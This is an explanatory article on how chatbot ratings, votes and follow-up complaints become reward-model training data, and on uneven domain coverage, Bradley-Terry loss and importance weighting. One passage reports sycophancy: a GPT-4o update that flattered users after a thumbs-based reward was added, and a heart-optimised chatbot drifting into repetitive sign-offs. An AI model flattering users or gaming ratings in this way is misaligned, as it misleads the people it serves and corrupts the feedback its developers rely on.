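# Uneven task coverage in user feedback and how reward models perform across domains

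## How ratings become a reward model

A reward model is a program that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers usually build one by further training a language model on human judgments of answers. They then use its scores to train the AI systems that people talk to, or to pick the best of several answers. The judgments come from paid annotators, visitors to public comparison sites and ordinary chatbot users. Nothing ensures that these judgments cover every subject evenly, so a reward model may learn from many judgments on some kinds of task and very few on others.

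### From a click to a training example

The most familiar rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating one response may allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic may also train on rated conversations, which it stores for up to five years and unlinks from the user's ID before using.

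*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a reward model on heart emoji reactions in Meta's AI chatbot. Users press and hold on a reply to pick the heart. The team stored each reply with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labeled it 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team repeated the examples with hearts until they made up 10% of a training set of one million. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, with a classifier in place of its usual word-predicting output, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

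A 0 in that scheme usually means the user gave no feedback, and that user may have been perfectly happy. Hearts were also concentrated in companionship chat, recommendations and personal writing, so a classifier can reduce its error by recognising the topic, without getting any better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

A side-by-side vote avoids that second problem, because both answers respond to the same prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes this kind of vote on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Google AI Studio occasionally asks its users for a similar choice, according to Google's *Feedback policies*. A vote for A yields a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt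 with a label marking the one the person judged better. Ties and missing votes often drop out at this stage. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) started with 641,277 conversation turns from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, and kept 137,293 decisive votes in French.

Thumbs, hearts and votes are explicit feedback because users give them in order to rate a response. Implicit feedback consists of judgments that researchers infer from what users do or say next. Usage varies, and Han and colleagues call their hearts "implicit". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort conversational feedback into praise and four types of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something missing. For example, a user who gets a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis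 suggests that the first answer fell short. Researchers can also infer preferences from physical behaviour. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze from 59 crowd workers. A reward model that used these traces reached 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used the text alone.

Implicit feedback is attractive because it is plentiful. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. In WildFeedback, a labelled collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they find dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in about 5%. They turn a complaint into a preference pair by using the answer that drew it as the rejected answer. The model being trained then sees the complaint and writes a new answer, which becomes the chosen one. No person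 compares the two answers, so the label depends on the assumption that the new one is better.

Complaints also mix judgments of quality with personal taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, that complaint doesn't apply to everyone who wants a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to filter out such cases, and it judged only 47.9% of the feedback relevant to all users with the same question. Praise can mislead too, since Liu and colleagues found that some of it came from users encouraging a model to go along with harmful requests.

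For these reasons, user feedback is often only one of the data sources for a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. It gave user signals such as thumbs ratings a supporting role because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Many of the conversations the annotators judged came from user traffic, though, so users' choice of topics still affected which tasks were rated.

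### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50%.

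Training starts from the labels and adjusts the scores to fit them. For each pair the loss, in the form that Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, and many others use, is

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure lowers its average over all pairs. If the person did choose A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is also larger (its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so 0.73 rather than 0.27).

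Two features of this formula matter for uneven coverage. It averages over pairs, so a subject that supplies 3% of the pairs supplies 3% of the terms, however important it is. It also calculates the probability only from the gap between two scores, regardless of how many judgments those scores are based on. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, and so would a gap of 1.0 on a subject that the training data barely covered.

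Each thumb or heart rates a single answer, so this feedback needs a different loss. Nie et al. and Han et al. both train a classifier on the yes-or-no labels to predict the chance that an answer gets a reaction.

### Three kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. In the standard design, as *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a language model processes the prompt and answer, and a final layer converts the model's internal representation of the text into a score. Papers also call this type a discriminative or explicit reward model, or a sequence classifier.

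A generative reward model instead reads the prompt with one or more answers and writes its judgment as text, often with reasoning first and a verdict such as "A" at the end. Some developers train a model specifically for judging, while others prompt a general-purpose model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference data, and the generative model ranked answers clearly better. Most of this advantage disappeared when they converted its verdicts into numerical rewards for training.

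The remaining kind comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The trained chatbot nevertheless implies one. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out, its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π_ref is usually the probability under the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely has a reward of about 0.3. These rewards fit into the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

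Researchers call this an implicit reward model, but the term is unrelated to implicit feedback, which is a source of labels rather than a way to compute a score. A DPO model can therefore learn from explicit votes, and a scalar model can learn from implicit feedback such as complaints.

How well a reward model performs in a given subject can depend on its type. *RMGAP* (2026) compared a scalar model with a DPO model built on the same base, and the scalar model did better on every measure reported. When Razin and colleagues trained both types on one general preference dataset, the DPO type did worse on paraphrased or translated test answers, but as well or better on mathematics and code. Differences between domains may therefore come partly from the reward model's design, as well as from its data.

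### What the scores do

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Errors in the scores can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour. When Han and colleagues put more weight on predicted hearts, users left up to 28% more of them, but strong optimisation could also produce repetitive sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

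Best-of-N leaves the chatbot unchanged. The system generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If four answers score 0.2, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9, the user sees the second. This is demanding for the reward model because an answer it badly overrates will tend to be selected. *RMGAP* found that picking the best of several answers is considerably harder for reward models than ranking two. Accuracy on test sets does seems to indicate how well a reward model will perform in best-of-N. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected. The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning.

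Some tasks can be scored without a learned reward model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when it has a definitive right answer to check against, as in mathematics or executable code. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a training pipeline that runs programs against test cases, checks fixed answers for an exact match, and uses learned reward models where answers can take many forms.

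A developer with a poor reward model for code can fall back on unit tests, but there is no equivalent for a condolence letter or for most advice about a family dispute. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimiser, and varied the prompts and the source of reward. On a mathematics test, the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% of the copy trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the chat-trained copy reached a win rate of 61.2% and the mathematics-trained copy only 29.9%. Replacing the checker with a reward model on the mathematics prompts raised the latter figure by just 4.4 points, so the large gain needed open-ended prompts as well. Another language model judged the win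 rates, so their exact size calls for some caution, but the gap on AlpacaEval is still far wider than the gap on mathematics.

### Three mixes and one question

Whether task coverage is uneven depends on what it is compared with, so three distributions need to be distinguished. The usage mix is each task's share of everything people ask an AI system. The feedback mix is each task's share of the conversations that carry a rating or another usable judgment. The target mix is the mix of tasks on which whoever uses the reward model wants it to work well.

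Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, of which 6,000 are about writing, 3,000 about coding and 1,000 about health. Users rate 200 of them: 150 about writing, 44 about coding and 6 about health. The operator worries most about bad health advice and sets its targets to reflect that concern.

| Task | Usage mix | Feedback mix | Target mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Coding | 30% | 22% | 30% |
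| Health | 10% | 3% | 30% |

Health is 10% of the traffic but only 3% of the feedback, and the operator wants it to count for 30%. Dividing the 30% target by the 3% feedback share gives health an importance weight of 10. Operators do make this kind of choice. For example, Nie and colleagues sampled conversations so that their mix, including users' goals, matched either the original traffic or preset levels.

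To find out whether the six health ratings were enough, researchers would test the reward model on a domain slice, the part of a test set that covers one subject or task type. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 73% of the pairs to which it assigns 73% confidence. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE).

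Suppose a reward model scores 75% on writing and 60% on health. Scarce health feedback is an obvious possible cause, but the gap could also appear because health answers are harder to judge, because the people who labelled them disagreed more, or because the underlying language model is weaker in medicine than in writing. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether scarce feedback made the reward model worse on health, and more ratings might do little about some of these causes.

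## Usage and rating records: which tasks get judged

To tell whether feedback on health questions is scarce, researchers need to know health's share of both feedback and usage. Published records rarely give both for the same product. AI companies mostly report what people ask, while public voting sites release what their visitors judged. Researchers can compare the two, but any gap may reflect who uses each platform as well as what people choose to rate.

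A task's share of the feedback depends on how often people ask for it and how often they rate the result:

feedback share = usage share × (rating rate for the task ÷ overall rating rate).

In the invented service from the previous section, users rated 6 of 1,000 health conversations (0.6%) and 200 of 10,000 conversations overall (2%). Health therefore made up 10% of usage but only 3% of feedback (6 of 200 rated conversations). Its share of feedback would also be 3% if users rated every task equally often but only 3% of conversations were about health. The operator could make up for a low rating rate by requesting ratings more often after health answers, but if usage were low, it would have few health conversations to request them for.

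### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, is the most detailed account of ChatGPT use. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted individual messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Three groups of topics made up nearly 80% of use: practical guidance (28.3% of messages), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice, brainstorming, and questions about health, fitness and beauty.

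Computer programming made up only 4.2% of all messages, including personal ones. Technical help, which combines programming with mathematics and data analysis, made up about 10% of work messages.

The mix of tasks also changed quickly. Over one year, writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages and technical help from nearly 12% to about 5%. Ratings that matched usage when a developer collected them could therefore be a poor match a year later.

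The top of the list has changed less. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia (mostly making and analysing images) at 7.8% of messages, still behind the same three categories. These updates cover accounts that individuals manage. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so they probably understate business and technical use.

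*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much these shares depend on who is sampled. It applies OpenAI's topic scheme to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. Self-expression, which covers greetings, talk about relationships, and games and roleplay, made up 16.7%, compared with 7.5% globally. The work share was 61.1%, compared with 37.3% globally. Within WildChat, the work share ranged from 40.9% for British users to 83.8% for Chinese users.

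Two collections of ChatGPT conversations, sorted with the same categories, can differ by a factor of two on a major topic. Ma and colleagues caution against reading the gaps as national differences, since the samples come from different sources and periods. An "over-representation" of that size can therefore appear between two usage records before anyone has rated anything.

High-stakes subjects are harder to find in these figures. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* adds that nearly two million questions a week are about insurance. Health may therefore be a more common subject than programming in the consumer product, although the two percentages come from separate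 analyses with different definitions.

The best available figure for law and government is a lower bound. Ma and colleagues found 144 conversations about Australian legislation, agencies or public services, or 0.4% of their sample. They counted only conversations that referred explicitly to something Australian, so they would have missed a general question about a contract. In OpenAI's global figures, roleplay can't exceed the 7.5% for self-expression, the category that includes it, unless the classifier counted some roleplay as fiction writing.

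Broad categories hide much of the unevenness in which tasks get rated. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations that 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for pay. An algorithm that grouped each country's conversations by topic picked out health and wellness in India and Brazil, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's scheme puts questions about symptoms and religious practice in the same category, "practical guidance". That category's share of ratings could match its share of usage even if almost none of the ratings concerned medicine. The donors were all paid online workers, so the topic shares describe them rather than their countries, but broad categories would hide such differences whoever took part.

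*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82–89% of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT in the 2025 study.

### What people vote on

The best-described set of ratings is a release of votes from LMArena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes that visitors cast between April and July 2025 on answers from 53 models.

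The team grouped the prompts by subject rather than wording. They had a language model describe each prompt in 12 to 20 words, then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers so that similar meanings were close together. An algorithm divided these into 400 clusters, a compromise because smaller clusters describe a topic more precisely but contain fewer votes. A stronger language model then proposed broader categories, which the team corrected by hand, adding about a tenth of the categories and moving 13% of the clusters. The final version had 8 top-level and 53 mid-level categories.

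About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, including web pages, games, servers, network problems and questions about which language model to use. Jung and colleagues interpret this share as over-representation of developers and AI practitioners. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a similar skew towards technical users in an earlier collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was released in 2023 and contains about a million conversations. They attribute the skew to people choosing to use a non-standard interface.

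Medicine, law, public policy, cooking and home repair all have their own categories in the analysis. Jung and colleagues show the sizes of these categories as areas on a chart, without percentages, so they can't be compared exactly with usage. Medicine also appears twice, as "Health & Wellness" under everyday life and as "Medical & Clinical Analysis" under expert knowledge, so its share depends on whether the two are added together. Jung and colleagues do give a count for history and geopolitics, which had 2,895 prompts, or 2.1%. This is close to the average of about 2,560 per category (135,634 votes across 53 categories). The average for the 400 narrow clusters is about 340.

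These figures count votes, and a reward model can learn more from some votes than from others. Visitors asked 205 times, with only small changes of wording, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases even though the two answers often barely differed. A reward model trained on such pairs would be fitting nearly random choices.

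The problem is more serious in mathematics. LMArena labels 8,035 prompts (5.9%) as mathematical, which is good coverage by its standards. Jung and colleagues selected questions with a definite answer, had two language models check the responses, and kept the 2,143 cases where the models agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They made mistakes on things like discounts, taxes and square roots. In another 67%, both responses were right, yet voters still chose a winner more than half the time, apparently because of style.

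More votes of the same kind would average out careless clicks, but they wouldn't help with a tax calculation that most voters can't check. If a reward model trained on these votes did poorly in mathematics, noisy labels would be at least as plausible a cause as scarce ones. In 81 decisive comparisons on history and geopolitics, one answer took a side on a disputed question and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split with so few cases. The voters may have had different values, in which case no number of extra labels would produce a single correct preference.

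### When the ranking changes with the subject

An overall leaderboard dominated by coding votes might be least reliable for the subjects furthest from coding. To check this, Jung and colleagues ranked the chatbots separately in each of the 53 categories, leaving out ties. They then calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and the overall one, where 1 means the order is identical.

Contrary to the expected pattern, home maintenance was among the three closest matches, along with applied engineering and server storage, with a correlation above 0.93. Web development, a software category, matched much less closely, at 0.70, and data processing had the lowest correlation, at 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. In mathematics, the model minimax-m1 won 138 votes and lost 30, and ranked first,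 compared with 19th overall.

A subject with a small share of votes therefore doesn't have to have an unusual chatbot ranking, and a subject close to the site's main interest can still have one. Data processing and mathematics seem to differ because they reward precision, whereas most prompts on the site are lighter. These rankings compare chatbots, though, so they are weak evidence about reward models. The same few chatbots could win in both home repair and general conversation, while a reward model still failed to tell a safe repair instruction from a dangerous one.

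The rankings were reasonably stable. When the team repeated the procedure with between 100 and 600 clusters, 86% of prompts consistently fell into either the most divergent or the least divergent categories. This check doesn't directly test the 30% figure for software and AI.

### How large is the excess of coding?

Dividing LMArena's 30% by ChatGPT's 4.2% gives an over-representation factor of about 7. This ratio is sensitive to the usage figure, so the table shows how it changes when that figure varies and the 30% stays fixed.

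| Usage figure | Share | 30% divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, all ChatGPT messages | 4.2% | 7.1 |
| Technical help, all ChatGPT messages, mid-2025 | 5.1% | 5.9 |
| Programming, Australian WildChat | 6.1% | 4.9 |
| Technical help, Australian WildChat | 9.0% | 3.3 |

None of the rows is a proper match. LMArena's 30% covers more than programming, since it includes questions about which AI model to choose. Technical help is also broader than programming because it includes mathematics, which Jung and colleagues put in a different category. The usage figures also leave out people who code in Codex or through a company account, and adding them would shrink the ratio further.

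The sources also use different units. The ChatGPT study counts messages, LMArena counts votes, and Ma and colleagues count conversations. The choice of unit can change a task's share a lot, because some tasks take more turns than others. In the Australian data, conversations about health, fitness and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, while translations averaged 1.35. Counting turns instead of conversations would therefore multiply the ratio of health to translation by 2.3.

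My reading would be that coding is over-represented on LMArena by a factor somewhere between 3 and 7 compared with consumer chat.

Coding's excess is large, but it reduces the share of votes left for other subjects by only about 27%. If coding rises from 4.2% to 30%, everything else falls from 95.8% to 70%. If that loss fell evenly, health, at 5% of usage, would still get about 3.7% of the votes, or around 5,000 on LMArena.

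Reweighting the votes to match ChatGPT usage would give coding an importance weight of 0.14 and the other subjects an average of 1.4, which is mild. Health or law would be scarce only if the people who vote neglected those subjects in particular, beyond the reduction caused by coding's large share. That may well be the case, but the 30% figure doesn't establish it.

The right comparison also depends on the product. A company building a coding assistant might want far more than 30% of its feedback to be about code, in which case LMArena's data would contain too little code.

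### Two samples from one product

Comparing LMArena with ChatGPT can't separate the effect of who visits a site from the effect of what they choose to rate. *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing rating behaviour alone. It uses two samples of about 100,000 conversations each between US users and Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, from January to September 2024. One is a uniform sample of all conversations, and the other contains only conversations in which the user left at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

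To learn which kinds of work AI is useful for, the team had a language model match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities from O\*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. A conversation could match several activities, and the user's goals matched about three on average. In the uniform sample, the most common goals involved learning and communicating, followed by explaining and writing.

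With these two samples, one could divide an activity's share of rated conversations by its share of all conversations to get its relative rating rate, the factor in brackets in the formula at the start of this section. Differences between platforms would not affect the result. Tomlinson and colleagues did not need this ratio. They took usage shares from the uniform sample and used the rated sample only for the thumbs ratings, because they suspected strong selection bias in which users give ratings and which tasks receive them.

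Their explanation involves two effects that are easy to confuse. Some kinds of user may give feedback more often than others, which would change how many ratings each task receives. Users who perform certain tasks may also be more critical, which would change how many of those ratings are negative. The first effect would leave a reward model with too few examples of some tasks, while the second would give it plenty of examples but wrongly train it to treat answers on one subject as worse than answers on another.

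Tomlinson and colleagues ranked activities by their share of positive feedback, including only those that appeared in at least 1% of rated conversations, or roughly 1,000 conversations. Six of the 15 best-rated activities involved researching health, culture, law, policy or society, so users rated many conversations on these subjects, at least on Copilot. Visual design and data analysis made up most of the bottom 15.

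Other activities fell below the 1% line. O\*NET groups its activities into 41 broad types, and in 14 of them no single activity was common enough to include. These 14 included repairing equipment, operating vehicles, hiring and negotiation. This must be partly because people seldom asked for many of these things. Only 127 of the 332 activities accounted for at least 0.05% each of what users in the uniform sample were trying to do.

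High approval for health and law may also reflect how clear and polite the answers were, rather than whether they were correct. A person who looks up a symptom can judge clarity and politeness, but often not accuracy. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes Chatterji and colleagues on a similar pattern in ChatGPT, where messages seeking information or advice get better direct feedback than requests to produce something. A wrong fact is easier to miss than a wrong chart or a program that doesn't run.

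### What the correlation of 0.75 means

Tomlinson and colleagues distrusted the thumbs ratings, so they also had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task. Across activities, the share of positive thumbs in the rated sample and the completion rate in the uniform sample had a correlation above 0.75.

The activities that users rated well were mostly ones where Copilot seemed to complete the task, which is decent evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry information about quality. Completion rates for each activity were also consistent between the two samples, which suggests that users weren't rating only failures or only successes.

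However, the correlation doesn't measure how evenly the ratings cover the activities. Suppose Copilot completes 90% of writing tasks and 70% of data analysis tasks, and that 85% of the ratings for writing and 60% of those for data analysis are positive. Writing ranks higher on both measures, and it still would if users rated one writing task in 50 but only one data analysis task in 5,000. Having fewer ratings would make the data analysis average noisier but wouldn't otherwise change the correlation.

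The correlation of 0.75 is also little evidence about single ratings. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the random variation due to mood and taste, but a reward model trains on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which still contain it. The correlation also means that one measure accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other (0.75 squared), so some groups of users could still be consistently harsher.

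The completion judge is also unreliable. In a separate check on WildChat conversations, its agreement with two human raters was 0.29 and 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with each other was only 0.25, so people evidently also find it hard to decide whether a chatbot has finished someone's task. If the judge and the users both rate fluent answers too highly, that shared error could explain part of their agreement.

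### Feedback from follow-up messages

Implicit feedback should have a different bias from thumbs ratings, because it depends on the user continuing the conversation. A user who copies a translation and leaves gives no correction or complaint to learn from. Turn counts from Ma and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. After the opening turn, conversations about health, fitness or self-care average 2.13 more turns, compared with 0.39 for data analysis and 0.35 for translation. A health conversation therefore offers about six times as many chances for implicit feedback as a translation conversation.

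Tutoring had the same average as health, and conversations about relationships were close behind at 2.96. A developer who mines follow-up messages could therefore get relatively good coverage of personal advice and poor coverage of quick, self-contained jobs, roughly the reverse of the worry about LMArena. Most follow-up messages are probably just the next question and contain no judgment of the previous answer, so there will be far fewer usable labels than messages. The share of usable labels may also differ between subjects. A student who has misunderstood an explanation has a reason to come back and say so, while someone who has received bad medical advice may not find out until later, if at all.

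### Do coding, writing and roleplay dominate?

Some of the evidence supports the common assumption that user feedback consists mostly of coding, writing and roleplay, and some contradicts it.

Coding is the largest theme on LMArena, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that use of Anthropic's Claude leans towards coding and mathematics, but coding is a minor topic in consumer ChatGPT. Writing is more consistently prominent. It makes up 28% of messages in OpenAI's figures and 33% of Australian WildChat conversations, and it is among the main goals on Copilot. Much of this writing is editing or translating text the user supplied, which has to be judged differently from a short story. In the Australian sample, translation (9.1%) was slightly more common than fiction (8.5%).

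The share of roleplay and companionship depends most on the product. Companionship chat was a major source of hearts on Meta's chatbot, whereas the whole self-expression group is small on ChatGPT. That group can grow fast in particular populations. Among the Australian WildChat users, self-expression was generally below 10% of conversations until late 2024 and reached 60% in June 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a more gradual rise in their four countries, where mainly self-expressive conversations grew from a few percent to around a fifth over three years.

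Reward models trained separately on LMArena votes, Meta's hearts and Copilot's thumbs ratings would therefore have different gaps. Checking whether a given model was trained on enough medical or legal feedback would require counting those examples in its own training data after removing ties and duplicates.

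## Why scarce feedback could produce uneven accuracy

Suppose only 2% of the pairs in a reward model's training data concern law. The model might judge legal answers badly, because those pairs have little weight in training and because a few hundred examples may be too few to learn from. But the shortage might make almost no difference if most of what makes an answer good is the same in every subject. We can't settle which is true by theory alone, but we can work out what each possibility predicts.

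### The loss as a sum over domains

The Bradley-Terry loss is an average over all pairs, so one can regroup it by domain:

total loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_kL_k,

where q is a domain's share of the feedback mix and L is the average loss on its pairs. Training changes the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the total. Domains share most of these parameters, so an adjustment that improves scores for code can also alter scores for legal advice.

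If coding supplies 50% of the pairs and law 2%, coding has 25 times as much influence on a shared parameter, assuming the average corrections are equally large. Suppose an adjustment lowers the average coding loss by 0.01 and raises the average law loss by 0.2. The total loss changes by 0.5 × (−0.01) + 0.02 × 0.2 = −0.001. Training makes the adjustment because the total loss falls, even though the average law loss rises by 20 times as much as the average coding loss falls.

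This happens only where the domains conflict, and a large network can often find parameters that suit both. Conflicts may still take a long time to resolve. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on votes from public forums, where people usually preferred the longer of two answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. These results concern answer length rather than subject, but a rare subject with its own standards could suffer in the same way.

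Scarce feedback can affect learned scores even without shared parameters. A theorem in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) covers a simple case in which each answer has its own score and all scores start equal. After one training step, the differences between scores are proportional to the differences in wins minus losses. An answer that won 40 of 50 comparisons has 30 net wins, while one that won 4 of 5 has 3. Both won 80% of the time, but the second answer's score has moved only a tenth as far from its starting value.

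### Different prompts or different standards

A difference between the feedback mix and the target mix is usually called covariate shift. The prompts and answers change, but people would still judge any given pair the same way. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) includes a fairly clean example, in which models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both.

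A separate problem is that the standard for a better answer can change. Le and colleagues use some datasets about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and detailed instructions for something dangerous could be rated the better answer for helpfulness but the worse one for harmlessness. Similarly, visitors to a site where people vote on answers might prefer a confident legal answer, while a lawyer would prefer one that asks for the missing facts.

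Importance weights can correct for covariate shift as long as every domain in the target mix has some pairs. They don't help with a change of standard, because giving more weight to the visitors' legal votes would only fit the model more closely to the visitors' standard.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 preference pairs and wants a reward model that works well on a different mix of subjects from the one in those pairs.

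| Domain | Pairs | Feedback share | Target share | Accuracy | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 50% | 20% | 85% | 0.4 |
| Writing | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 78% | 1 |
| Roleplay | 1,500 | 15% | 10% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Medicine | 300 | 3% | 25% | 66% | 8.3 |
| Law | 200 | 2% | 15% | 64% | 7.5 |

The same model averages 80.4% accuracy over the feedback mix and 74.0% over the target mix. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would therefore overstate its accuracy on this developer's target mix by 6.4 points.

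Multiplying each pair's loss by its importance weight makes the training loss match the target mix on average. Medicine and law then account for 40% of the loss instead of 5%, but that 40% comes from only 500 pairs. The effective sample size measures the cost:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

If losses vary equally within every domain, the weighted average loss over 10,000 pairs is as noisy as a plain average over about 2,740 pairs drawn from the target mix.

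The ratio of 10,000 to 2,740, about 3.7, also measures how poorly the feedback covers the target. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a closely related coefficient to bound the reward error when a chatbot's answers move away from the data used to train its reward model. The bound is a worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller.

Collecting another 10,000 pairs in the same mix would double the developer's effective sample size to about 5,470. Adding just 600 medical and 400 legal pairs instead would raise it to about 6,600, provided that the new labels were as good as the old ones.

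### Why importance weights can fade

Reweighting existing pairs instead of collecting new ones can have little effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

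*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains that once a model can classify every training example correctly, continued training with the usual loss moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Weighting examples differently changes how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives the intuition that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies don't move the boundary.

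The reward model's loss behaves the same way. When the chosen answer leads by a large gap z, the loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying it by the weight of 7.5 on legal pairs gives about e^(−(z − 2.0)), because ln 7.5 is about 2.0, so the weight has the same effect as requiring a lead about 2 points larger on those pairs. An extra 2 points is large relative to a typical gap of 3 but very small relative to one of 40.

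Schemes that change the weights during training can have the same problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for very wide networks in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, and their result covers most methods that concentrate on the worst-performing group. A small penalty on large parameters didn't help unless it noticeably worsened the fit to the training data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. When the loss fell more slowly for large gaps, the weights kept their influence, and test accuracy was up to 9 points higher than with the reweighted standard loss.

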